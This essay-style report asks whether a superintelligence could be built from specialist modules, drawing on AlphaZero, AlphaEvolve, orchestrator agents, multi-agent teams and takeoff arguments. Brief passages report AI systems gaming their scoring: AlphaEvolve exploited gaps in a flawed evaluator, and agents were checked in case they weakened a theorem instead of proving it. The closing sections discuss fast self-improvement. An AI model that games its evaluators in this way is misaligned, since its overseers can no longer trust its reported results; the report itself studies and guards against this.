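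3. When the game ends, the rules give the result *z*, which is 1, 0 or −1.
4. Training adjusts θ to reduce (*z* − *v*)<sup>2</sup> − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖<sup>2</sup>. This brings *v* closer to the actual result and **p** closer to the search's choices, while the last term keeps the settings small.

The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. The network then learns to guess those moves immediately, so the next search starts from better guesses and can find even better moves.

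DeepMind's researchers played 100 games against a leading program in each game:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days of training | 60 | 0 | 40 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after less than two. Training was this fast because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating games at once. One chip would have taken more than two years to generate the games they produced in four hours. Once trained, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it must have been much better at choosing which ones to examine.

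*Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that a method could be both general and strong. Silver and colleagues applied this general method to each game separately, training a new network each time. They ended up with three specialists, and the one that played chess could not play Go. All three used the same network design and almost the same settings. Silver and colleagues adjusted only the amount of random exploration for each game, based on the typical number of legal moves.

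AlphaZero doesn't refute the trade-off objection, because no network had to be good at two games. It does count against Tooby's conclusion that there can be no master algorithm, because one short procedure produced better players than programs that experts had refined for decades. Still, all three games have fixed rules, two players, no hidden information and a clear result. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) note that this kind of search cannot make its play as hard as possible to exploit in games such as poker. Methods designed to do that usually struggle with games with very many possible actions or more than two players.

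### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Rich Sutton thinks results like AlphaZero's follow a pattern. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers often get quick improvements by building their own knowledge into a program, but as computing gets cheaper, a more general method that uses much more of it eventually overtakes that program.

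If Sutton is right, builders of a modular superintelligence should work mostly on the procedure that makes specialists rather than the specialists themselves. But his lesson is about what happens over decades. At any given time the computing budget is fixed, and a specialist with built-in knowledge may be the best one available.

The economist Robin Hanson drew a different conclusion from AlphaGo Zero, the earlier program that learned Go by playing itself. Yudkowsky had taken its success as evidence for his side of the foom debate. Hanson replied in 2017 that computer scientists already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or predicting one number from others. He said that all these tools together had come nowhere near human-level AI, and that AlphaGo Zero might be just one more. He thought a system with wide abilities would probably need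 thousands of good modules, and that being much better at learning would mean being better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning.

AlphaGo Zero's success at one board game is consistent with both views. Large language models are much stronger evidence against Hanson's view, since a broadly similar training procedure has given them skills in many fields at once. Hanson's point still holds for tasks with little data, and for tasks with no good way to score an attempt, where a better learning procedure cannot make up for the missing score.

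### A brain that makes its own modules

The human brain may also use one learning procedure to make many specialists. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts this idea with the view, held by Tooby among others, that evolution shaped most of the brain's modules separately. On the learning view, people are born with a general way of learning, a reward system, a rough brain layout and a small set of simple circuits. Regions of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, then become specialised through experience.

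The article's main evidence comes from brain regions that have taken on unusual jobs. In a study from 2000, researchers rerouted nerves from the eyes of ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. That region developed the kind of edge detectors found in the visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as normal. Some blind people find their way by clicking and listening to the echoes, and brain scans show that they process the echoes largely in regions that sighted people use for vision.

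The article also proposes that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, act as a controller. It compares them to a computer's central processor and suggests that they learn which parts of the cortex to use for each task. This would make the brain a system of modules under one controller, like the toolbox, except that the brain learns most of what its modules do.

One argument for evolved modules is that the same brain regions do the same jobs in almost everyone. But regions that receive the same inputs in everyone could also learn the same jobs. The size of the genome also supports the learning view, because its about 3 billion letters are far too few to list the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Innate modules are still possible, though, because a short set of instructions can describe a large and regular structure.

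The ferret experiment shows that a brain region used for one sense can learn to serve another, but it is much weaker evidence that any region could learn to plan a company's finances. Human learning is also slow, and nobody lives long enough to master every profession. The brain is therefore a good example of how one procedure can produce many modules, but not of how it could quickly produce all the specialists a superintelligence would need.

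### Systems that write algorithms

AlphaZero's procedure changes a network's settings, while newer systems write the specialist as a computer program. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the best-known of these. The user provides a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each attempt. AlphaEvolve picks some of the best programs so far, prompts language models to improve them, runs the new versions and stores their scores. A small, fast model suggests many ideas, and a larger one suggests fewer but better ones.

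Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They usually asked it for a program that searches for a solution, not for the solution itself. One slow request to a language model could then produce a program that tried millions of possibilities in a couple of minutes. The best result often came from a chain of specialised programs that AlphaEvolve made for different stages of one problem, with broad searches early on and fine adjustments later. Most problems took no more than a few hours to set up, and on one of the easier ones the team beat the best published result with a few dollars' worth of requests to a cheap model.

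In an earlier test on more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The method taught in schools needs 64, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. The saving grows with the size of the grid, because the method also works on grids made of smaller grids. For grids of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, it needs about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

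AlphaEvolve matched the record for 38 of the 54 grid sizes it was tested on, beat it for 14 and fell short for two, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). Other researchers have since built on the 4-by-4 result. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 48 multiplications that no longer needs complex numbers.

AlphaEvolve also has practical uses. One of its programs schedules jobs in Google's data centres and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power. Another cut training time by 1% for the Gemini models, which AlphaEvolve runs on. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's short-term storage, a job that had taken people months. A logistics company used AlphaEvolve to improve its delivery routes by 10.4%.

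Other groups have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. Cognizant's *How a Self-Improving AI Agent Broke a Decade-Old Math Record* (2026) describes an agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, that wrote its own program for fitting 27 circles into a square. The result beat a 2011 record by 0.023%.

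Li and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to develop a general search method together with specialised knowledge for each game. They kept the two apart because a single program tended to adapt to the quirks of particular games. They also had to score them separately, since good knowledge of a game can make a poor search method look strong. They compared the resulting methods with 15 established methods in more than 400 game environments. The new methods were consistently among the best, even in games not used to develop them.

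All these systems could test a candidate program by running it. The agents in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) could not, because their programs were for quantum computers far larger than any that exist, and ordinary computers cannot simulate such machines. Teams of agents based on Gemini 4 instead had to prove that each program was correct and stayed within a stated limit on computing resources, and the proof-checking software Lean verified the proofs. The agents reduced the resources needed for a fusion research simulation by a factor of 11.8, and for two chemistry simulations by factors of 8.2 and 2.5.

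The agents' largest improvement, a factor of 290, was for calculating a common mathematical function. Most of it came from a first stage in which they used only designs that an ordinary computer could test in seconds. The second stage used proofs, which made new kinds of program possible, and reduced the resources needed by another 11%.

The systems differ mainly in how they score an attempt:

| System | What it made | What scored the attempts |
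|---|---|---|
| Lehrach and colleagues | Programs containing a game's rules | Records of five games |
| Cognizant | A program for packing circles | The total radius, after a check for overlaps |
| Li and colleagues | Search methods for many games | Results of matches |
| Shirobokov and colleagues | Quantum programs | Proofs of correctness and cost |

In each case, people chose the task and the standard of success. A flaw in that standard can ruin the result. Georgiev and colleagues found that when their evaluator checked a condition at only some points, AlphaEvolve could exploit the gaps between those points. Shirobokov and colleagues had separate software compare every submission with the original specification, in case an agent made a theorem easier instead of proving the original.

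In one geometry problem, AlphaEvolve found much better solutions as soon as the mathematicians told it that such solutions existed. It also did better when an expert in the problem was using it. Some of the skill behind these results therefore came from the people who set the tasks.

### Is making specialists a form of general intelligence?

The readers of Armstrong's post who proposed a "skill acquisition module" suggested that it would not itself be generally intelligent. AlphaZero's training procedure fits that description. It can produce an excellent player for each of several games, but it is not a general intelligence, because it depends on people to choose the games and supply the rules. It cannot notice that a shop is losing customers, decide that the shop needs a sales forecast and work out how to score one.

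Systems based on language models already do more of that work. Bäuerle and colleagues present an assistant that turns a mathematician's description into a problem statement, a starting program and an evaluator. Another assistant checks the evaluator for known loopholes. Some first drafts had errors, which the mathematicians corrected. But the models can write such drafts only because they already contain some knowledge of many subjects.

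The more of these steps a system takes over, the more general it has to be. A system that could recognise almost any need, specify the task, build a specialist and judge the result could achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence as this ability, so the system would qualify even if it played chess badly without its chess program.

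The tool-builder still needs general intelligence, but the critics have given little reason to think the kind it needs is impossible. They deny that one mind can excel at every task, but the tool-builder only has to excel at building specialists that are each excellent at their own task. It could still be uneven and build excellent tools for the wrong jobs. If asked to reduce homelessness, it might produce an excellent forecast of rents when the city needed someone to negotiate with landlords.

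## Are today's strongest AI systems built from specialists?

The strongest public AI systems of late 2026 are general-purpose language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Their developers train them on text, code and problems from many fields together, so they resemble the single learning method more than the fixed toolbox or the tool-builder. But many language models have internal parts called "experts", use other programs as tools or work in teams, and some of these arrangements look much more like specialists under a controller.

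### Do skills rise together?

Language models that do well in one subject, such as mathematics, tend to do well in others, such as coding, which would not happen if their skills were unrelated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how similarly different benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) rank models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. At a correlation of 0.73, a model that beats another on one benchmark also beats it on the second roughly three times out of four.

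Factor analysis goes further and estimates how much of the variation in all the scores a single hidden quantity could explain. In the simplest version, a model's score on a benchmark is

x = λg + e,

where g is the model's general ability, λ is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and e is everything else. If the scores and g are on a standard scale, g explains a share λ<sup>2</sup> of the variation in that benchmark. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied this method to 156 language models and 10 benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variation overall, and λ was above 0.76 for every benchmark, so the factor explained at least 58% of the variation even in the benchmark that depended on it least.

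Other studies found a weaker factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) attributes almost 70% of the variation to it and finds up to three factors larger than chance would produce. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the largest component accounts for only about half the variation. Results depend on which tests the researchers include. Ten algebra tests, for example, would produce one strong factor in almost any group of models or people. *ADELE technical blog* compares two 2023 studies, one that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one that found a single factor, and attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that leave out important abilities.

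These results seem to count against the trade-off objection, but the models vary so much in age and computing power that differences between them could hide trade-offs within each one. The correlations between people's abilities have the same problem. Epoch AI warns that release dates affect its figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

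Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all the tasks, so raising it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but they improve them all at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, and also if a company had a fixed set of specialists and upgraded every one each year.

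After the general factor is removed, the second component in Epoch AI's data favours models that are good at operating computers and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models of 2024 and 2025 scored highest on it, which is why it is called "Claudiness", and GPT-5 scored lowest. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect. The pattern is not evidence that coding harms mathematics. The method requires the second component to be unrelated to the first, whose main weights are all positive, so the second was bound to have some negative weights.

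A strong general factor is also different from wide ability. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities and not simply their number. A superintelligence made of modules might beat people at everything and still have almost no general factor, because each module could be good or bad independently of the others.

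### Mathematics and chess

If the competition objection is right, specialists should beat generalists in each field. Mathematics is the clearest case against it. Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AlphaProof learned to write proofs in the formal language Lean by a method based on AlphaZero's, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the systems spent up to three days on a single problem, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours for all six.

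At the 2025 contest, general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. They worked from the problems in ordinary English and finished within the time limit, though Google DeepMind had given its model extra practice in mathematics. The comparison with the previous year is also uncontrolled, because the problems were different and the later systems benefited from another year of progress.

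General models have since taken on formal proofs as well. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general model, took 17 hours to write and verify a proof about fluid motion in Lean. The work still relied on one specialist, the Lean checker, which is a narrow program that mathematicians trust partly because it is narrow.

Dedicated chess engines kept their lead over general models for longer. OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament for general language models that Google's competition site Kaggle held in August 2025, but the games included blunders that a good club player would avoid. By then, the chess engine Stockfish had been far stronger than the best human players for more than a decade. A general model that can run programs has little need to catch up, because it can act as the controller of a fixed toolbox and use Stockfish, which is free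 to download.

### Robots

Robotics is harder to divide up because a robot has to both understand its task and move precisely. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine general language models direct a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints and a camera on its head. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes how each model wrote and ran code to direct the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks and could save instructions for later. The scored runs then took place in rooms with a different layout and lighting.

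GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5, and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. It fully succeeded at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor. All nine models earned full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages. But none got any laundry into a washing machine, and they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Grasping was the main difficulty. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot had squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers.

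This arrangement is partly a fixed toolbox, with a broadly capable controller and one specialist for balance. The models were also tool-builders to some extent, because they wrote code and kept what worked. Better tools can matter as much as a better model. Laurente-Ticong describes a separate experiment in which the group Robocurve had GPT-6 or a later Astra model stand bottles upright with real robot arms. The group first used the original control software, then tools developed through OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

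The new tools let the model adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. The model succeeded in all ten attempts, up from five out of ten, while the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4 and the average cost of running the model fell from $164 to $13.

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested more directly what a general model adds to a specialist. They gave several language models control of robots at different levels of detail. When the models moved a robot arm directly in a simulated kitchen, even the best completed only 5.5% of the tasks. The models did far better when they supervised a specialised network that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements.

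However, the network usually did worse under supervision than alone. Interference from older models destroyed most of its performance, while the best models preserved nearly all of it. The strongest models helped substantially only on tasks the network could not do by itself. A controller can therefore make a good specialist perform worse, so part of its job is to detect when the specialist needs no help.

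Speed is another reason to keep specialists. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, while the language models they tested produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. They had to pause the simulation between commands so the models could keep up.

Newer general models need less help with movement. GPT-6 Astra briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, ahead of models built for robotics, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. It could specify the gripper's exact positions itself, though it stopped for seconds at a time to think. *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, from the same publication, found that Astra did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled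 with precise ones, such as inserting tubes into a rack, where the specialists were better. A couple more precision tasks might have put a specialist first. The scale objection applies to rankings like this one, whose order depends on how many tasks of each kind the test contains.

Roboticists disagree about whether the specialists will last. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Understanding Robots that one large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton thinks Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes, and it is too large to run on a robot, which would need a small local model in case its internet connection failed. Some companies already combine large models with specialists. Epoch AI notes that the robot maker Figure has used OpenAI's models to plan robot tasks, and that Elon Musk has described the language model Grok as the future "orchestration layer"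 for Tesla's Optimus robots.

### What the experts inside a network do

Many large language models use a design called a mixture of experts, which sounds like a toolbox inside the network. In each such layer, a small router scores a set of subnetworks, the experts, for every token (a word or piece of a word) and activates only the few with the highest scores. The layer's output is

y = Σ<sub>i</sub> g<sub>i</sub> E<sub>i</sub>(x),

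where x is the network's internal representation of the token, E<sub>i</sub>(x) is the output of expert *i*, and g<sub>i</sub> is the weight the router gives it, which is zero for every expert it did not choose. The main purpose is to save computing power. The Chinese model Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion adjustable settings but uses only 22 billion of them for each token.

Researchers have disagreed about what the experts specialise in. Some found experts for broad subjects such as biology or coding, and others found that the router responds mostly to particular words or grammar. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) collected passages on which each expert had a large effect, then had one language model describe what the expert seemed to do and another test the description on new passages. After labelling hundreds of experts, they concluded that most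 do small, specific jobs. One expert might close brackets in LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics, without specialising in mathematics or even in LaTeX as a whole.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied individual neurons, the small units inside each expert, in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. In six models, they selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most to each kind of text, including medicine, mathematics, code and Chinese. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. Random selection would give an overlap of about 6%.

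The neurons for one subject were spread unevenly over many experts. Zhou and colleagues found that 13% to 23% of the experts held most of the neurons that mattered for only one subject, and the router used those experts more often for that subject. The same experts also worked on other subjects. This explains how earlier researchers could find signs of subject specialists but no clear boundaries between them.

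A mixture of experts is therefore a case of the single learning method, because one training process shapes the router and all the experts. It also partly confirms the prediction of Goldfeder and colleagues that a broad system would recover specialisation internally. But an expert is not the kind of specialist the toolbox needs. It cannot answer a legal question on its own, because it handles single tokens in one layer and depends on all the other layers.

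The router is not broadly capable on its own either. It only scores the representation x, and it can be this simple because, in later layers, the earlier layers have already encoded in x much of what the token means in context. A controller for separate programs would have to get that information from somewhere else.

### Small controllers and large ones

Other systems choose between complete models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router in ChatGPT sent each message either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasoned for longer. The router was a narrow controller choosing from a fixed set of models, but both models were generalists that differed mainly in speed and depth. The router failed for several hours on the first day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent.

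In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) built a more ambitious controller. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to solve problems in several steps by calling on a search engine, a code interpreter, specialised models for coding and mathematics, and large general models including GPT-5. They rewarded it for answering correctly, quickly and at low cost, and for following the user's preferences about tools. They also varied the available tools and their prices from one problem to the next, so that the controller could not memorise which tool to use.

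They tested the result, Orchestrator-8B, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Controller | No tools | Search and code | Search, code and other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without the extra training | 3.2 | 4.7 | 30.6 |
| Orchestrator-8B | not tested | not tested | 37.1 |
| GPT-5 | 23.4 | 35.1 | 21.2 |

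Orchestrator-8B scored slightly higher than GPT-5 equipped with search and code tools, at less than a third of the cost per question. Although GPT-5 was good at answering questions, it was evidently not good at choosing which model should answer them. It did worse when it could delegate to other models, because it gave most of the work to the weaker GPT-5-mini.

This comes close to testing whether a thin layer of general intelligence is enough for a controller. The small model was very weak alone and strong with tools, as the thin-layer view predicts. But those tools included GPT-5, so the model could pass a hard question to a generalist instead of working out which narrow specialist to use. On a test of customer service tasks, it called GPT-5 in about 40% of its steps. Much of the system's general intelligence was in the tools it called. A stricter test would let the small model call only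 specialists.

Su and colleagues also replaced many of the helper models with ones Orchestrator-8B had not seen in training, and gave it only a description of each. It scored 22.0% on the exam, compared with 17.8% for the next best controller, Claude Opus 4.1. So it had learned something about delegation that carried over to new tools. Even a small language model is broad in the sense that it can read a question and a tool description on almost any subject.

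Some developers put the larger model in charge. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a conversational assistant built from a fixed set of components, the most capable of which is the controller. The controller, a version of Qwen3-235B-A22B, decides which tools to use and what to do next. A model about a third of its size then writes the reply and cannot choose actions. The developers picked the smaller model for writing because replies are long and have to arrive quickly.

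A single agent can also switch roles. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) replaces a team with one agent that has a library of skills, and finds that the agent can perform about as well with much less computation and delay. But once the library passes a certain size, the agent gets worse at choosing from it, mainly because some skills resemble each other. For example, "draft a contract" and "revise a contract" would be easier to confuse than "draft a contract" and "plot a graph". Sorting the skills into groups and choosing a group first reduces the problem.

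### When a team does worse than one agent

An agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools and reacting to the results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark. In one kind of team, an orchestrator assigned the work and combined the results, much like the controller in the modular reply. Teams and single agents had the same tools and about the same amount of computation.

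| Task | Single agent | Team with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | 28.2% |

The team did much better at financial analysis because the work divided naturally. One agent could read the news and regulations, another could study company filings, and a third could assess the effect on operations. In *Minecraft*, a single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the result. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check supplies that every agent could already see, and it used up its computation on messages.

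Using a team changed performance by an average of −0.3% across all the benchmarks and kinds of team. Teams with an orchestrator took about 28 turns per task, compared with seven for a single agent. The orchestrator helped with integration, since its teams less often forgot facts they had already established. Teams did worst overall when their agents worked separately and nobody checked the results before combining them.

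Kim and colleagues also propose that a team tends to help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and to hurt when it succeeds more often. The reasoning is plausible, because a strong agent leaves less room for improvement while the overhead of coordination remains. The 45% figure is much less certain. It is the ratio of two estimated effects, one of which the data could not distinguish from zero. The other loses its statistical significance once the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks.

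In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the 45% rule on about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They compared a single agent with a team made up of an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that handled the database and an adviser on company policy. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other, with an average loss of 28 percentage points in the main analysis. It lost by 13 and 22 points in the two comparisons where the rule predicted a gain. With no limit on computation, the team at best matched the single agent in those two, while using 5.5 times as much computation.

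Part of the loss may come from a flaw in the design. The orchestrator never saw the technical descriptions of the database tools, and when told to change a record, the database agent failed to follow the order exactly about three quarters of the time. Yang and Shi built a corrected version but did not run it on the full set of tests. Their result is therefore weak evidence about well-designed teams, but a good example of what happens when a controller knows too little about its specialists.

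Neither experiment fully tests the modular reply, because the agents in a team were usually copies of one model with different instructions. Telling a copy that it is the policy adviser gives it no new knowledge of policy. Dividing the work among copies therefore adds all the overhead of communication without the main benefit of specialists, which is that each is better at something.

Kim and colleagues tested teams that mixed stronger and weaker models. Strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one, which supports the idea that a controller can be less capable than the agents it directs. But mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made entirely of the stronger model. They did not test models trained for different fields.

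### The 10,000 agents behind the Navier–Stokes result

The largest team of this kind solved a famous problem in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can. A fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The team had about 10,000 agents working at once and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

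The agents were copies of one general model, which OpenAI had not released. They could run code and search a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they sometimes don't, and it encouraged the groups to explore different approaches. The groups had different assignments, but OpenAI describes no separate training for particular roles.

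The system therefore resembles Bostrom's collective superintelligence more than a fixed set of tools. Its members gained their ability through a single learning method, and each could follow the others' mathematics, which avoids much of the integration problem. Copies risk sharing the same blind spots, and giving them different questions and approaches was a way to reduce that risk.

The agents worked largely on their own. During the Navier–Stokes effort they produced about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or about one message for every 48,000 tokens. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that teams do best when the work divides into parts that agents can pursue separately. OpenAI did not report how far one agent would have got with the same computation, so it is unclear how much of the success came from teamwork rather than the model.

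People and a general AI system, both broadly capable, shared the work a single controller would have done. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by mathematicians at OpenAI. People chose the problems and assigned the agents. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, a general coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

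During the project, OpenAI switched the agents to a new version of the model that had received further training. That one round of training improved thousands of agents at once, whereas OpenAI might have had to improve thousands of separate specialists one by one.

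## Would a system of modules improve itself quickly?

Improving separately trained specialists one by one could be slow. Speed matters because Bostrom expects a machine that becomes better than people at designing AI to become vastly more intelligent within a few years at most, and perhaps within days. The machine would design a better version of itself, which would be a better designer, and so on. The growth objection is that a collection of separate skills has no single quantity whose growth would lead to further growth.

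A system could be superintelligent without improving itself if people built all its modules. The growth objection is therefore about how suddenly a superintelligence could arise and whether people would have time to react.

### James Fodor's dilemma

James Fodor (not the Jerry Fodor who wrote about modular minds) argues in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses:

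- the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do
- a single measurable quantity, rather like IQ
- skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end.

People design AI, so a machine that is better than people at everything will be better at designing AI too. This step uses the first sense of intelligence, as many skills. But the claim that intelligence will then grow in proportion to itself uses the second sense, as a single quantity, because a collection of skills has no single growth rate. Even if intelligence is a single quantity, a machine could have enough of it to pass every IQ test and still be useless at building AI.

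Fodor therefore rates a quick takeoff as highly unlikely in the first sense and likely in the second. Fodor reverses these ratings for gaining Bostrom's whole set of "superpowers", such as hacking and social manipulation. The argument also fails if it relies on skill at planning, since a good planner may have no talent for languages or for influencing people.

The equation that Fodor has in mind is

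rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design work going into the system, and recalcitrance is how much of that work it takes to add the next unit of intelligence. Once the system does most of its own design work, its optimisation power rises with its intelligence. In one of Bostrom's examples, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18. He offered the equations behind his examples only as illustrations, and said that treating intelligence as one-dimensional was a simplification.

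Defenders of the modular reply answer the scale objection by saying that a superintelligence needs no overall level of intelligence, only a high level in each field. In saying so, they accept the premise that Fodor wants, and they can't then use an overall level to explain why its intelligence would grow explosively.

### Many small improvements

In *The Betterness Explosion*, Robin Hanson imagines someone who discovers a theory of "betterness", uses it to become better at everything, including the theory itself, and soon rules the world. Nobody worries about this, because "better" summarises many different qualities. Hanson thinks "intelligent" is much the same, so making something broadly more intelligent means improving a wide range of abilities, and there is usually no quick way to do that. The main exception is removing a handicap, as when a heavily drugged person gets better at almost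 everything once the drug wears off.

Hanson's *Is The City-ularity Near?* compares minds with cities. The land around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because of how its people are organised, but nobody understands in depth why that organisation works so well. Cities improve as people get many details right, and Hanson expects minds to improve the same way. In a later passage that Luke Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson adds that high-level architecture made only a modest difference in 60 years of AI research. Large language models have since made that record less persuasive.

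*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about self-improvement in 2008. Hanson imagines a company, UberTool, whose engineers use tool A to improve tool B, B to improve C, and C to improve A. He accepts that such cycles contribute to growth, but says that they usually run out quickly. He tests this against history and finds only three cycles strong enough to change the growth rate of the world economy substantially.

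The closest real case to UberTool was computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart's team. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could be tools for making better tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team's tools did not make it radically faster at improving them, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concludes that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

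Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart's cycle was too weak to be a fair test because it didn't change the engineers' brains, whereas an AI could change the equivalent of its brain.

### Feedback without a single quantity

UberTool's cycle also shows a gap in Fodor's dilemma. Improving each tool leads to improvements in the others, even if the three have no common measure. A commenter on Fodor's essay similarly argued that an AI could make progress on several variables at once.

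For example, suppose that a system has a programming module and a testing module. Better tests help it improve the programming module, and better programs help it improve the testing module. If P and T are their levels, each measured relative to where it started, a simple model is

dP/dt = aT and dT/dt = bP.

Neither skill appears in its own equation, but both eventually grow exponentially at a rate of √(ab). If a is 10% per month and b is 40%, the rate is 20% per month, and both skills double about every three and a half months.

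Now add a physics module whose level, Q, depends on the programming module:

dQ/dt = cP.

The physics module doesn't help improve programming here, but as long as c is above zero, Q also eventually grows by 20% per month. If c is zero, the physics module never improves, however good the programming becomes.

In MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, Rob Bensinger asks whether, if an AI found a series of improvements to its programming ability, its physics and psychology modules would improve too or lag far behind. This is close to asking whether c is above zero. Bensinger prefers the philosopher David Chalmers's version of Bostrom's argument, which doesn't mention intelligence. That version assumes that systems can create better programmers than themselves, and that programming ability goes together with various other reasoning abilities.

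The speed of improvement would probably differ from field to field. A better programming module can write faster simulations, which would help with much of physics. It can also learn more from existing records of human behaviour, but no program can use those records to show how voters will react to a kind of message that nobody has ever sent. The psychology module would therefore improve at first and slow down as it used up the available data.

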